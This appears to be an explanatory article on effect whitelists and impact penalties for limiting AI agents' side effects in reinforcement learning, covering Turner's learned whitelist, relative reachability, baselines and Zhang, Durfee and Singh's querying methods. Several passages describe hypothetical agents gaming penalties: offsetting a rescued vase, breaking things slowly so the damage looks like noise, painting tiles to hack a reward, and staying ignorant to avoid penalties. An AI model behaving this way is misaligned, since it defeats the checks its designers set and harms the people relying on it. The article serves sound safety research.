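# Effect whitelists and impact penalties: two ways to keep an AI agent's side effects small

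## What a side effect is and how an agent can be made to avoid it

Effect whitelists and impact penalties are methods of keeping an AI agent from damaging its surroundings while it does its job. Both aim to limit side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. An effect whitelist lists the kinds of change the agent may make, and any other change is either penalized or forbidden. An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed the world. The main proposals date from 2015 to 2020 and belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward.

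### Reward, policy and value

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions, from which the agent picks one at every time step. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of small worlds of this kind. The agent stands on one cell of a grid no larger than ten by ten, moves up, down, left or right, loses 1 point per step, and in several of the worlds gains 50 points on reaching a goal cell.

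A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy, usually the best one. Later rewards normally count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor a little below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 50 ten steps away is worth about 45 now. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action first and acts as well as possible afterwards.

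The no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step, matters more here than in most of reinforcement learning. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. One natural way to measure what an action did is to compare what follows it with what follows a no-op.

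### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. A vase of water is in the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the vase has no effect on the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compare a version of this case with a second one, in which an agent has to make an omelette and breaks some eggs. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so irreversibility alone can't distinguish a side effect from a necessary part of the task. The difference is that the agent can avoid the vase by taking slightly longer, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A good method should stop the agent from breaking the vase and still let it break the eggs.

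Leike and colleagues distinguish what the designer wrote from what the designer wanted by giving each of their worlds two functions. The agent receives a reward function, but it never observes the performance function, which scores its behaviour by what people want. In the side-effect problem the two functions differ, and the agent becomes good at maximising reward rather than performance.

Not every side effect is a disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the knocked-over vase as an example of an outcome that is worse than having no agent but far from catastrophic.

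### Why nobody can list the harms in advance

A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to think of each such harm. Leike and colleagues call explicit lists of safety constraints labour-intensive and brittle. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give a more basic reason for the difficulty: any model of a complex setting is incomplete, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it, so an agent's actions can have consequences that its model leaves out.

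Penalizing an agent for listed harms reduces those harms, but someone has to know which actions to list. In an experiment in *RLVP* (2026), a penalty on specified, checkable actions cut destructive actions by a factor of six compared with training on outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands than before.

Amodei and colleagues connect this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, and so do Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. In classical logic, a program can't conclude from these rules that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. The programmer has to add that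 as a further rule, and M actions and N properties require almost M times N further rules. Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem with a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A robot's designer has the same problem as the logicians, but with what should not change rather than what does not change. The logicians' default predicts that an untouched vase stays whole, but it gives the robot no reason to leave the vase untouched. The designer needs a default that penalizes the robot for any change unless there is a reason for it.

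There is a reasonable case for such a default. Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in the environment. A designer can foresee the first part fairly easily but mostly cannot foresee the second. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can substitute for the second part, though only roughly, since some changes are improvements.

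### Penalties and constraints

Most proposals of this kind share one formula. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at every time step, a total reward of

**r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)**

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. The baseline b is the state that s′ is compared with, and d measures how far apart they are. The penalty weight β sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward. In other papers it is written λ or μ.

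In an invented example, the agent keeps the gridworld rewards of 50 for finishing and −1 per step, and the detour around the vase takes two extra steps. A broken vase and a set of broken eggs each count as a deviation of 1, penalized once. With β at 10, walking through the vase would save 2 points but incur a penalty of 10, so the agent goes around it. Breaking the eggs to make an omelette incurs the same penalty but earns 50, so the agent cooks. With β at 1, the penalty is too small to stop the agent from breaking the vase, and with β at 60, it is large enough to stop the agent from making the omelette.

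The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the penalty's weight. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They doubt that this is safe, because the designer might lower the weight a million times without any result, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, are more hopeful about the same procedure after trying a range of weights in gridworlds, though lowering the weight too far in a gridworld does no real harm.

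Even a penalty weight that works usually reduces some useful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a recent example in which language-model agents do one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

The alternative to a penalty is a hard constraint, a rule that the agent may not break for any reward. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but find them too rigid as a general defence against side effects. For example, an agent that must never make the starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, because it could not restore the eggs afterwards.

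The rigidity of a whitelist is also its appeal, because an agent under a penalty will accept any side effect if the reward is large enough. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed capping the task reward and leaving the penalty unbounded, so that no gain could outweigh an enormous impact.

### Compared with what?

The formula needs a baseline, and the choice has turned out to be surprisingly awkward. Researchers have mainly used three.

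The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began. It works while the agent is the only thing changing the world. If other things change too, those changes also count as impact. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the moving hands of a clock count as impact, so the agent can lower its penalty by stopping the clock. This incentive to stop other people or natural processes from changing the world is called clinginess, though Krakovna and colleagues call it interference.

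The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein use a stricter version, in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To give that possibility a definite probability, they imagine the switch-on signal travelling through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The clock's hands move in both versions of the baseline, so the agent is not penalized for their movement.

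The inaction baseline has its own problem, called offsetting, in which an agent collects the reward for a good result and then undoes the result so that the world matches the baseline again. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a vase on a conveyor belt that will break when it reaches the end, and an agent that earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

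To remove that incentive, Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its latest action with doing nothing. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, because the rescued vase is then part of the baseline. However, comparing the states after a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. Delayed effects can be detected by running both states forward with no-ops and comparing the results.

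People want an agent to undo some of its effects. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and forward runs, the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that the age of the change matters. Closing a door a minute after opening it is desirable, while reversing something done long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. No baseline in this group permits desirable undoing while blocking harmful undoing.

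Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless, which is mostly true for a cleaning robot. But if an agent driving along a winding road stopped acting at any point, the car would crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee also spills in the baseline.

### What counts as a change

The formula still needs a definition of d, the measure of deviation. It can't simply measure physical change, because every action goes on rearranging atoms forever. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that calculates that its work has nudged the Earth enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would add very little to that. The measure also depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues point out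 that a spinning fan can be described as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Armstrong and Levinstein add that only predictable changes should count. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes differently because of the apricots and swings a close election. They would still call the AI's impact low, because the change wasn't predictable.

Any workable method therefore has to single out some changes and ignore the rest, and the designs differ in which changes they penalize by default. "Whitelist versus penalty" is a misleading name for the dispute, because the best-known learned whitelist also uses a penalty. A whitelist penalizes every change in the kind or condition of an object unless the list approves it. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) use no list and disregard the kind of object. Relative reachability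 penalizes the agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach, while AUP penalizes it for changing how much reward it could still collect if it pursued various other goals.

If the whitelist includes the change from whole egg to broken egg, an agent making an omelette can break eggs without penalty but is still penalized for breaking the vase. Relative reachability penalizes both, so the reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. The two methods also differ if the agent shoves a crate into a corner from which nobody can pull it out. A measure of lost options gives a substantial penalty for this, whereas a whitelist that tracks only kinds of object gives none, because the crate is still a crate.

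### From 2015 to 2018

Armstrong and Levinstein, then at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dated their manuscript 2015 and released it in 2017. It contains no experiments. Their most concrete measure compares the worlds with and without the AI on millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could seize much power without disturbing some of them. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among five practical research problems and suggested that designers might either define an impact penalty or have a system learn one over many tasks. Leike and colleagues published a test for side effects in 2017, and two standard deep-learning agents did badly on it. Specific designs followed in 2018. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in the first half of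 the year. On 16 June, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, discussed their measure in *Worrying about the Vase* and proposed the learned whitelist. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh published a scheme the same year that treats the whitelist as a constraint and asks the user about exceptions. By September, Turner had moved on from whitelists to the idea that became AUP.

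## The case for a learned list of permitted changes

A designer who forbids harms one at a time will miss some of them. With Turner's learned whitelist, the designer instead approves a few kinds of change and the agent incurs a penalty for any other kind, so nobody has to foresee a particular harm, such as a broken vase.

Turner meant the list as an extra precaution on top of the agent's ordinary reward. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested that one such precaution could serve many tasks, because side effects are similar even when the tasks differ. For example, knocking over furniture is probably bad whether a robot is moving boxes or washing floors.

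A list of permitted changes can separate the large effects a task requires from those it should avoid. A limit on the amount of change would be simpler, but it fails to do this in an example Turner takes from Taylor and colleagues, where a robot has to build a house for a homeless family. The robot should not tear down nearby houses for materials, but its work is supposed to change the family's life a great deal. Both are large effects, so the limit would also count against the purpose of the job. A list can permit timber to become a house without permitting a house to become timber.

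### How the agent gets its list

The agent first divides what it observes into objects. For each object, it keeps a probability distribution over what the object might be, such as 0.9 for a vase and 0.1 for a heap of shards. Rohin Shah (rohinmshah, 2018) suggests in *The Alignment Newsletter #11* that in systems of the time these probabilities might come from an object detector. The agent must also track each object over time, including when the object leaves the camera's view.

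The supervisor then shows the agent demonstrations, such as videos of acceptable behaviour. Whenever an object in a video changes from one kind to another, the agent adds that transition to the list. In Shah's example, the agent learns that it may turn a carrot into carrot slices. The supervisor doesn't have to write the entries or explain why each change is acceptable.

The list stays short because each entry describes a change in a single object rather than in the whole world. Suppose a kitchen holds twenty objects, each of which can be in any of five conditions. The kitchen has 5²⁰ possible states, about 95 trillion, which is too many for anyone to approve individually. But an object can change from one condition to another in only 5 × 4 = 20 ways. Turner compares this to a Bayesian network, which replaces one very large table of joint probabilities with a few small ones.

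The drawback of this saving is that the list does not specify which carrot the agent may slice, or when. If the demonstrations show a cook slicing carrots for soup, the list also permits the agent to slice the carrot that a child has just put on a snowman.

### What the agent pays

At each time step the agent compares its present beliefs about every object with its beliefs one step earlier. Where probability has moved from one kind to another along a transition that is not on the list, the agent pays in proportion to the amount that moved. With W for the list and λ for the penalty weight, the reward becomes

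**r_W(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) − λ · (probability moved along transitions not in W)**

with the last term added up over all objects.

Suppose the agent walks into the vase. Its belief moves from 0.9 vase and 0.1 shards to 0.1 vase and 0.9 shards, so the penalty is the 0.8 that moved times the weight. If the weight is 10, the agent loses 8 points, which is more than the 2 points it saves by not walking around the vase. If the weight is 2, it loses only 1.6 points, so it gains 0.4 points overall by breaking the vase. If the same 0.8 had moved from carrot to carrot slices, the agent would have lost nothing at either weight.

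Because the list changes only the reward, a designer can add it to most reinforcement-learning methods without redesigning them. Turner thought the extra computation might be negligible.

A working version also needs a rule for pairing losses of probability with gains when an object could be more than two things. Say the agent can't tell whether an object is a carrot or an orange candle, and gives each 0.5. It cuts the object and now believes 0.5 carrot slices and 0.5 candle stubs. If the agent matches carrot with slices and candle with stubs, only 0.5 has moved along an unlisted transition. If it matches carrot with stubs and candle with slices, the whole 1.0 has. The beliefs before and after are the same in both cases, so the designer has to choose the pairing rule.

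Penalizing an agent for changes in its beliefs could encourage it to learn as little as possible, as Abram Demski pointed out in a comment on a post by Turner (TurnTrout). Suppose an agent in a dim room assigns probability 0.5 to "vase" and 0.5 to "jug", then switches on the light and becomes 0.95 sure the object is a vase. The object hasn't changed, but 0.45 of the probability has moved from jug to vase. The demonstrations probably never showed a jug becoming a vase, so the agent would be penalized for the shift, which gives it a reason to leave the light off. Turner had also noticed the problem and assigned it to a different area of research, how to make agents want an accurate picture of the world. That may be the right place for it, but the incentive remains until someone solves it there.

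Demski raised a second worry, which Turner answered better. If an agent is already certain that it will break the vase, the breakage might not register as a change of belief, and the agent would incur no penalty for any plan it was certain to carry out. Turner replied that the agent compares its beliefs about the object at one time step with its beliefs at the next, rather than comparing the outcome with its expectations. Breaking the vase therefore incurs the same penalty however confidently the agent planned it.

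Noise causes a third difficulty. A recognition system's confidence fluctuates even when nothing in the room moves, so Turner reduces the penalty according to the probability that a shift in belief was only noise. This favours slow damage. If the agent's belief in the vase falls by 0.02 a step for forty steps, the total is the same 0.8 as before, but each step looks like noise and the agent may incur almost no penalty. Turner listed this as a way to cheat the penalty, and expected it to disappear in an advanced agent whose beliefs were reliable enough not to need the correction.

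The penalty can also stop some kinds of reward hacking, where an agent earns its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. In Turner's example, an agent has to find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal, and it has a can of blue spray paint. An ordinary agent may learn to paint red tiles blue. An agent with a whitelist would be penalized for each tile it painted, since "red tile to blue tile" is not on its list. An advantage of this design is that nobody has to foresee the trick. The penalty works here because the trick visibly changes an object. It would fail if a training video showed someone painting red tiles blue.

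Turner briefly mentions two further uses. An agent that can predict the results of its actions should learn to avoid actions that usually lead to unlisted changes, though the list does not make the training itself safe. A designer could also use a list for purposes that have little to do with safety, such as making an agent destroy only ships of certain colours in the video game Space Invaders.

### Direction, chains and quotas

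Each entry on the list permits a change in only one direction, so an entry that lets an agent turn shards into a vase doesn't also let it break a vase. Older proposals that measured physical distance did not account for direction. If impact is the total distance that particles have moved, mending a vase counts for as much as breaking it. One commenter on TurnTrout's post called direction a very important property because it lets a measure distinguish an agent that causes irreversible damage from one that prevents it.

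Permitting a change only in the direction demonstrated can be inconvenient. If the agent tracks doors as open or closed, and the only demonstration shows somebody opening a door, the agent can open doors without penalty but is penalized for closing them, so the supervisor has to demonstrate both.

Turner also describes the whitelist as provably "closed under transitivity", which means that if it permits changing A to B and B to C, it permits getting from A to C. For example, an agent that is allowed to turn logs into planks and planks into tables can turn a log into a table without being penalized at either stage.

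Shah objected in the comments that this holds only if the agent can actually make both changes, and only if it doesn't matter how hard they are. Going through B may be much harder than going straight from A to C. Suppose a kitchen agent's list contains "carrot to slices" and "slices to purée". If the agent has a blender but no knife, it can't use the permitted route, and it is penalized for blending the carrot whole. Shah proposed adding all such shortcuts to the list in advance, which a computer can do easily. Turner accepted the correction and explained that the claim had been about preferences: someone who approves of A becoming B and of B becoming C shouldn't object when A becomes C over time.

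That principle can fail when a person approves two changes in different circumstances. A household might be happy for a worn-out shirt to become cleaning rags and for oily rags to go in the bin, but not want the agent to turn a good shirt into rags and then throw them away. The agent could do this one step at a time even without the shortcuts, which only make it quicker.

The basic penalty applies to any unlisted change the agent observes, including changes it did not cause. Turner suggests a quota for each transition to excuse changes that would have happened anyway. The agent estimates how many times the transition would have occurred if it had done nothing, and is penalized only for occurrences beyond that number. Suppose a storm is going to blow two vases off a balcony. The quota for "vase to shards" is then two, and the penalty starts with the third broken vase. The agent needs a reasonably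 accurate model of what would happen if it did nothing to work out the quota.

Turner says that an agent with such quotas will do no worse than if it had taken no action, but concedes that even this may be undesirable. "No worse" is true only of the number of effects. If the agent carries both vases in from the balcony, its quota still allows two breakages, so it can knock over two other vases without penalty, however valuable they are. A quota for each individual object would prevent this, but the agent would then have to predict separately what would happen to each object. The quota also reduces clinginess without removing it.

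The quota also affects offsetting. Turner claimed that whitelisting avoids this fault, and the basic penalty does avoid it in the case of the vase on the conveyor belt. Taking the vase off the belt leaves it a vase, so the agent incurs no penalty for the rescue, but it is penalized if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks. A quota of one broken vase removes the penalty for putting it back, though the agent gains nothing by doing so. A commenter doubted that Turner's claim extended to bigger cases. If an agent cures cancer, more people stay alive, and they cause further changes. Unless the list covers the important long-term consequences of a cure, the agent has a reason to cancel them. Turner replied that the real problem there was clinginess, and that solving clinginess would remove it.

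### Distances instead of categories

Categories are a crude way to describe change. A chipped vase is neither quite a vase nor quite a heap of shards, and a designer who wants to cover such cases with categories has to keep inventing new ones. So Turner sketches a second version, in which each object is a point in a latent space, a learned space of numbers where similar objects lie close together. A change is then a movement from one point, z₁, to another, z₂. The agent records where each movement in the demonstrations started and ended, and measures how far a new movement is from the nearest one on its list:

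**cost(z₁, z₂) = minimum over listed changes of [ d(z₁, start) + d(z₂, end) ]**

Here d is ordinary straight-line distance, and the start and end have to come from the same listed change. A movement close to one in the demonstrations gets a small penalty, so the agent doesn't need an exact match. Shah had worried that the supervisor would have to list far too many transitions for any realistic task. The newsletter gives this version, together with learning from demonstrations, as a reason to think the method could scale.

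Suppose the space has two dimensions and the list contains a single change, from (0, 0) to (1, 0). In the table below, the fourth column gives the penalty under the formula, and the last column gives the penalty under an amendment explained after the table.

| Change | Distance between starts | Distance between ends | Cost | Cost with a direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listed change, (0, 0) → (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
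| A parallel change, (0, 1) → (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The reversal, (1, 0) → (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A small drift, (0, 0) → (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No movement at (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reversal gets a penalty of 2, so this version still distinguishes a change from its reverse. The parallel change also gets a penalty of 2, although it is the same movement applied to a slightly different object. The formula compares positions, not directions of movement, so having learned that moving to the right is acceptable does not reduce the agent's penalty.

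The last two rows are stranger, because a drift of a tenth of a unit gets a penalty of 0.9, nearly half that of a full reversal, and an object that doesn't move at all would get 1. Turner intends the formula for observed changes, so objects that stay where they are are presumably exempt, but the drift is still penalized. A drift from (5, 5) to (5.1, 5) gets a penalty of about 13.5 because the object is far from anything in the demonstrations. As written, the formula measures how unfamiliar a change is, and the size of the change has almost no effect on the penalty.

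Turner offers the formula only as one possible formulation, and suggests picturing the listed changes as one-way wormholes. The formula gives the distance from z₁ to z₂ for a traveller who walks to the mouth of a wormhole, passes through, which adds no distance, and walks on from the exit. The picture is better than the formula because it also lets the traveller walk straight there. If the penalty is the length of the shorter route, an object at rest incurs no penalty and a drift of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.1, wherever it happens.

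Even then, the penalty depends a good deal on how often the agent measures. Suppose it makes the permitted change from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in ten equal steps. The original formula gives each step a penalty of 0.9, for a total of 9, and the direct route gives each step 0.1, for a total of 1. The same change made in a single step has no penalty. A carrot does not become slices all at once, so a working system would need to recognise where a change begins and ends.

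### The gridworld test

Turner tested the version with categories in 100 randomly generated grid worlds that contained objects and were at most five by five cells. The agents earned their reward by reaching a goal square as quickly as possible, and the task itself had no reward or penalty for breaking objects. One agent used plain Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the Q-value of each action by trial and error, and the other used Q-learning with the whitelist penalty added.

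Turner simulated imperfect object recognition without a camera, drawing the agent's confidence in each object's true category from a bell curve centred on 0.8 and cut off at 0 and 1. The curve's spread ranged from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. At the lowest setting the agent's confidence was always 0.8, and at the highest most confidence values fell between about 0.63 and 0.98.

The plain agent always reached the goal, but it broke more than 80 objects over the 100 worlds at every level of noise. At reasonable levels of noise, the agent with the whitelist completed every world without breaking anything. As more noise made its recognition worse, it began to fail some worlds, at most about 10 of the 100, but it still broke almost nothing. A safety measure should fail this way, with the agent missing some goals rather than breaking objects.

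The result shows that the penalty works as designed and tolerates some noise, but it is far from showing that whitelisting solves the problem of side effects. The objects all belonged to categories the agent already had, which removed the hard part of the problem, and no one else was moving about in these worlds. Plain Q-learning is also a weak baseline, since nothing in its reward discouraged it from breaking things. An agent with a simple hand-written penalty for broken objects would probably have done just as well, and comparing against one would have been a better test of the value of a list.

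The number of test worlds is also small. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, an agent that breaks nothing in 100 worlds could still break something in as many as 3% of worlds of the same kind. At that rate, a household robot that crosses a room a hundred times a day would break something about three times a day, which would be poor performance.

### What the design assumes

Turner states the conditions the method needs without claiming that they hold. The agent's picture of the world must divide into separate objects. It need not recognise a forest, the trees in it and their bark all at once, and it may leave out things like the sky that are hardly objects. Its ontology, the set of objects and categories in which it describes the world, must also capture the vast majority of harmful side effects, directly or indirectly. Turner's example of an indirect case is pollution. The agent may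 have no category for dirty air, but it will be penalised once the dirty air starts to change things it does have categories for. The ontology must also persist as the agent learns.

The latent-space version replaces the second condition with a slightly weaker one, that the learned space captures most of the side effects that matter. Shah had a more basic concern, and did not want to rely on being able to identify one part of an AI as its ontology. Shah did accept in the newsletter that an object detector could supply the ontology in a current system.

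If the conditions do hold, there is a strong argument for the whitelist. An incomplete list, Turner writes, "means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". If someone forgets to list a permitted change, the agent is less useful, and they will probably find out when it refuses to do something, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden changes leaves the agent free to do harm. Shah called the approach "safe by default" and compared it to computer security, where engineers also prefer listing what to allow over listing what to block.

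This is the best argument for a whitelist, and it is mostly right, but it does not cover entries that get onto a learned list by mistake. If somebody drops a glass in the background of a cooking video, "glass to shards" goes on the list along with "carrot to slices", and the agent may then break glasses without penalty. A list of categories is easy to read and edit, so the supervisor can delete the entry, but only after noticing it. A list of points in a latent space is much harder to check by eye. Turner hoped that designers could have a model generate examples from the space to preview the changes the agent would be free to make.

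A missing entry can also do more harm than a missed opportunity. Suppose a fire starts and the only way to let someone out is to break a window. If no demonstration has shown a window breaking, the agent is penalized for the rescue. Clinginess adds to the problem, because an agent penalized for every unlisted change it sees has a reason to stop other people from making such changes.

Turner's penalty lets the agent break the window if the reward for the rescue is large enough, and Turner counted this among its advantages over a strict rule. An agent under a strict rule would do anything to avoid an unapproved effect, and might be unable to act at all when every available plan has one. But an agent under Turner's penalty will also break the vase if the reward is large enough.

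## The case for forbidding every unapproved change and asking the user

Making the whitelist a hard constraint would protect the vase, but could leave the agent with no permitted plan. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) keep the constraint and let the agent ask the user whether other changes are allowed. The agent never makes a change the user hasn't approved, and it chooses its questions so that it needs only a few.

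### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues describe the world as a list of features, such as the agent's location, the position of each box and whether each door is open. The agent sorts these features into three groups. It may change *free* features but must never change *locked* ones. Features the user hasn't ruled on are *unknown*, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

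Each feature belongs to one particular object, unlike an entry on Turner's list, so the user can let the agent move one box but not the box beside it. However, the agent may change a free feature in any way. Zhang and colleagues mention finer permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance, but leave them out of the main method.

A *safely-optimal policy* is the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The agent can find one by linear programming, a standard way to maximize a sum under linear constraints. The quantities to solve for are the occupancies x(s, a), where x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking an action in a state at the start and again two steps later gives an occupancy of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The program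 is:

**maximize Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)**

**subject to Σ x(s′, a′) = γ · Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀) for every state s′**

**and x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed**

The first line is the total reward. In the second, the left-hand sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, γ is the discount factor, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and δ is 1 for the starting state s₀ and 0 for any other. This line ensures only that the agent doesn't act in a state more often than it arrives there. The third line is the whole safety rule. It doesn't include the reward, so the rule applies however much reward the agent could gain by breaking it.

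The rule forbids even temporary changes, so the agent can't open a locked door and then close it. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding "revertible" features, which the agent may change if it restores them before it finishes.

### Which questions matter

In their example, a robot in the corner of an office has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The request implies that the robot may change its own location and the switch, but the user hasn't mentioned the carpet, the boxes or the doors. The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The robot could instead go through door 1, which is already open, move box 1 or box 2, and open door 2. It could also walk around all the boxes and open door 2, which takes longer. Only the user knows whether the boxes contain something fragile.

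Each of these routes changes something unknown, so the robot can't take any of them yet. Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user, and many of the answers wouldn't affect the plan. To find which features could affect it, the robot works out its best route under different possible answers. A *dominating policy* is one that is best under at least one set of answers, and a feature is worth asking about only if some dominating policy changes it.

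The robot first supposes that the user would permit everything, finds the best route and notes what it changes. It then supposes that the user has locked some of those features, plans again, and continues until nothing new turns up. In the office it has to plan only five times:

| Features supposed locked | Best remaining route | Unknown features changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | Carpet |
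| Carpet | Move box 1, open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2, open door 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Around the boxes, open door 2 | Door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | None |

Box 3 and door 3 never appear in the last column, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. The four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot can skip 11 of these. For example, its best route with the carpet locked doesn't touch box 2, so locking box 2 as well makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every dominating policy. In the worst case, though, each additional relevant feature doubles the number of plans.

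### Choosing the best few

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has some safe plan and may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. The robot doesn't know how likely each answer is, so it guards against the worst case. It compares each possible query Q with every other query Q′ of the same size, under every set C of features that the user might really permit:

**choose the Q with the smallest value of max [ u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) ]**

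Here u(Q, C) is the value of the robot's best safe plan once the user has answered Q, and the maximum is over all Q′ and C. The difference in brackets is the *regret*, the value the robot loses by asking Q when Q′ would have been better. The chosen question is called the *minimax-regret query*.

Suppose a robot has a safe route that takes 10 minutes. It would need 4 minutes if it could cross carpets A and B, 4.5 if it could cross A but had to go around B, and 5 if it could cross only carpet C. It is allowed to ask the user about two of the carpets.

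| Carpets in the query | Worst case | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The user would refuse A and allow C | 5 |
| A and C | The user would allow A and B | 0.5 |
| B and C | The user would allow A and B and refuse C | 6 |

The robot should ask about A and C, even though the fastest route crosses A and B. A greedy method that starts from the fastest route would ask about A and B, and might take the 10-minute route when a 5-minute one was available.

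Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6×6 grid with 10 carpets. The robot had to get from the bottom-left corner to a switch at the top right, moving north, east or northeast. It lost a random amount of up to 1 point for each bare cell and nothing for carpeted cells, so it generally preferred carpets, but it didn't know which carpets the user would mind it dirtying. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed one safe route. They ran 1,500 trials with the carpets in random places and scored each query from 0 (the smallest possible worst-case regret) to 1 (a useless query).

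The method always found an optimal query. Brute force, which evaluates every possible query about the relevant carpets, did too, but it became much slower as the robot was allowed to ask about more carpets. A greedy heuristic called Chain of Adversaries often did as well as the method when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, but it fell behind as that number increased. When the robot could ask about nearly all of the relevant carpets, even random queries were good. Among the plotted settings, the method's lead was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

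These results measure the quality of the questions. They provide little evidence about safety, because the constraint guarantees that the robot obeys, and the grid contained nothing the robot could damage except the listed carpets.

### When the agent has no safe plan

The method needs a safe plan to start from, and the office robot has none until the user answers a question. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user. A safe plan must also reach the goal, since otherwise the robot could satisfy the rule by standing still. This time the robot has an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change, and it tries to keep the average number of questions low.

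Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. Both require opening a door, but one also dirties a carpet and the other moves a box. The user will permit the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. If the robot first asks about the change most likely to be permitted, it asks 2.24 questions on average. If it first asks about the door, it asks 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

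The simpler of the two heuristics finds this order by scoring each feature. To prove that no safe route exists, the robot needs a locked feature on every route. To prove that one exists, it needs a free feature in every minimal set that could block all the routes. Here those sets are the door alone and the carpet and box together. A yes for the door puts a free feature in one of the two sets, and a no closes both routes, so the door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The carpet scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The other heuristic estimates how many questions remain, which takes more computation but works better when the odds are lopsided. If the door has a 90% chance of permission and the carpet and box have 10% each, this heuristic needs 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 for the simpler one.

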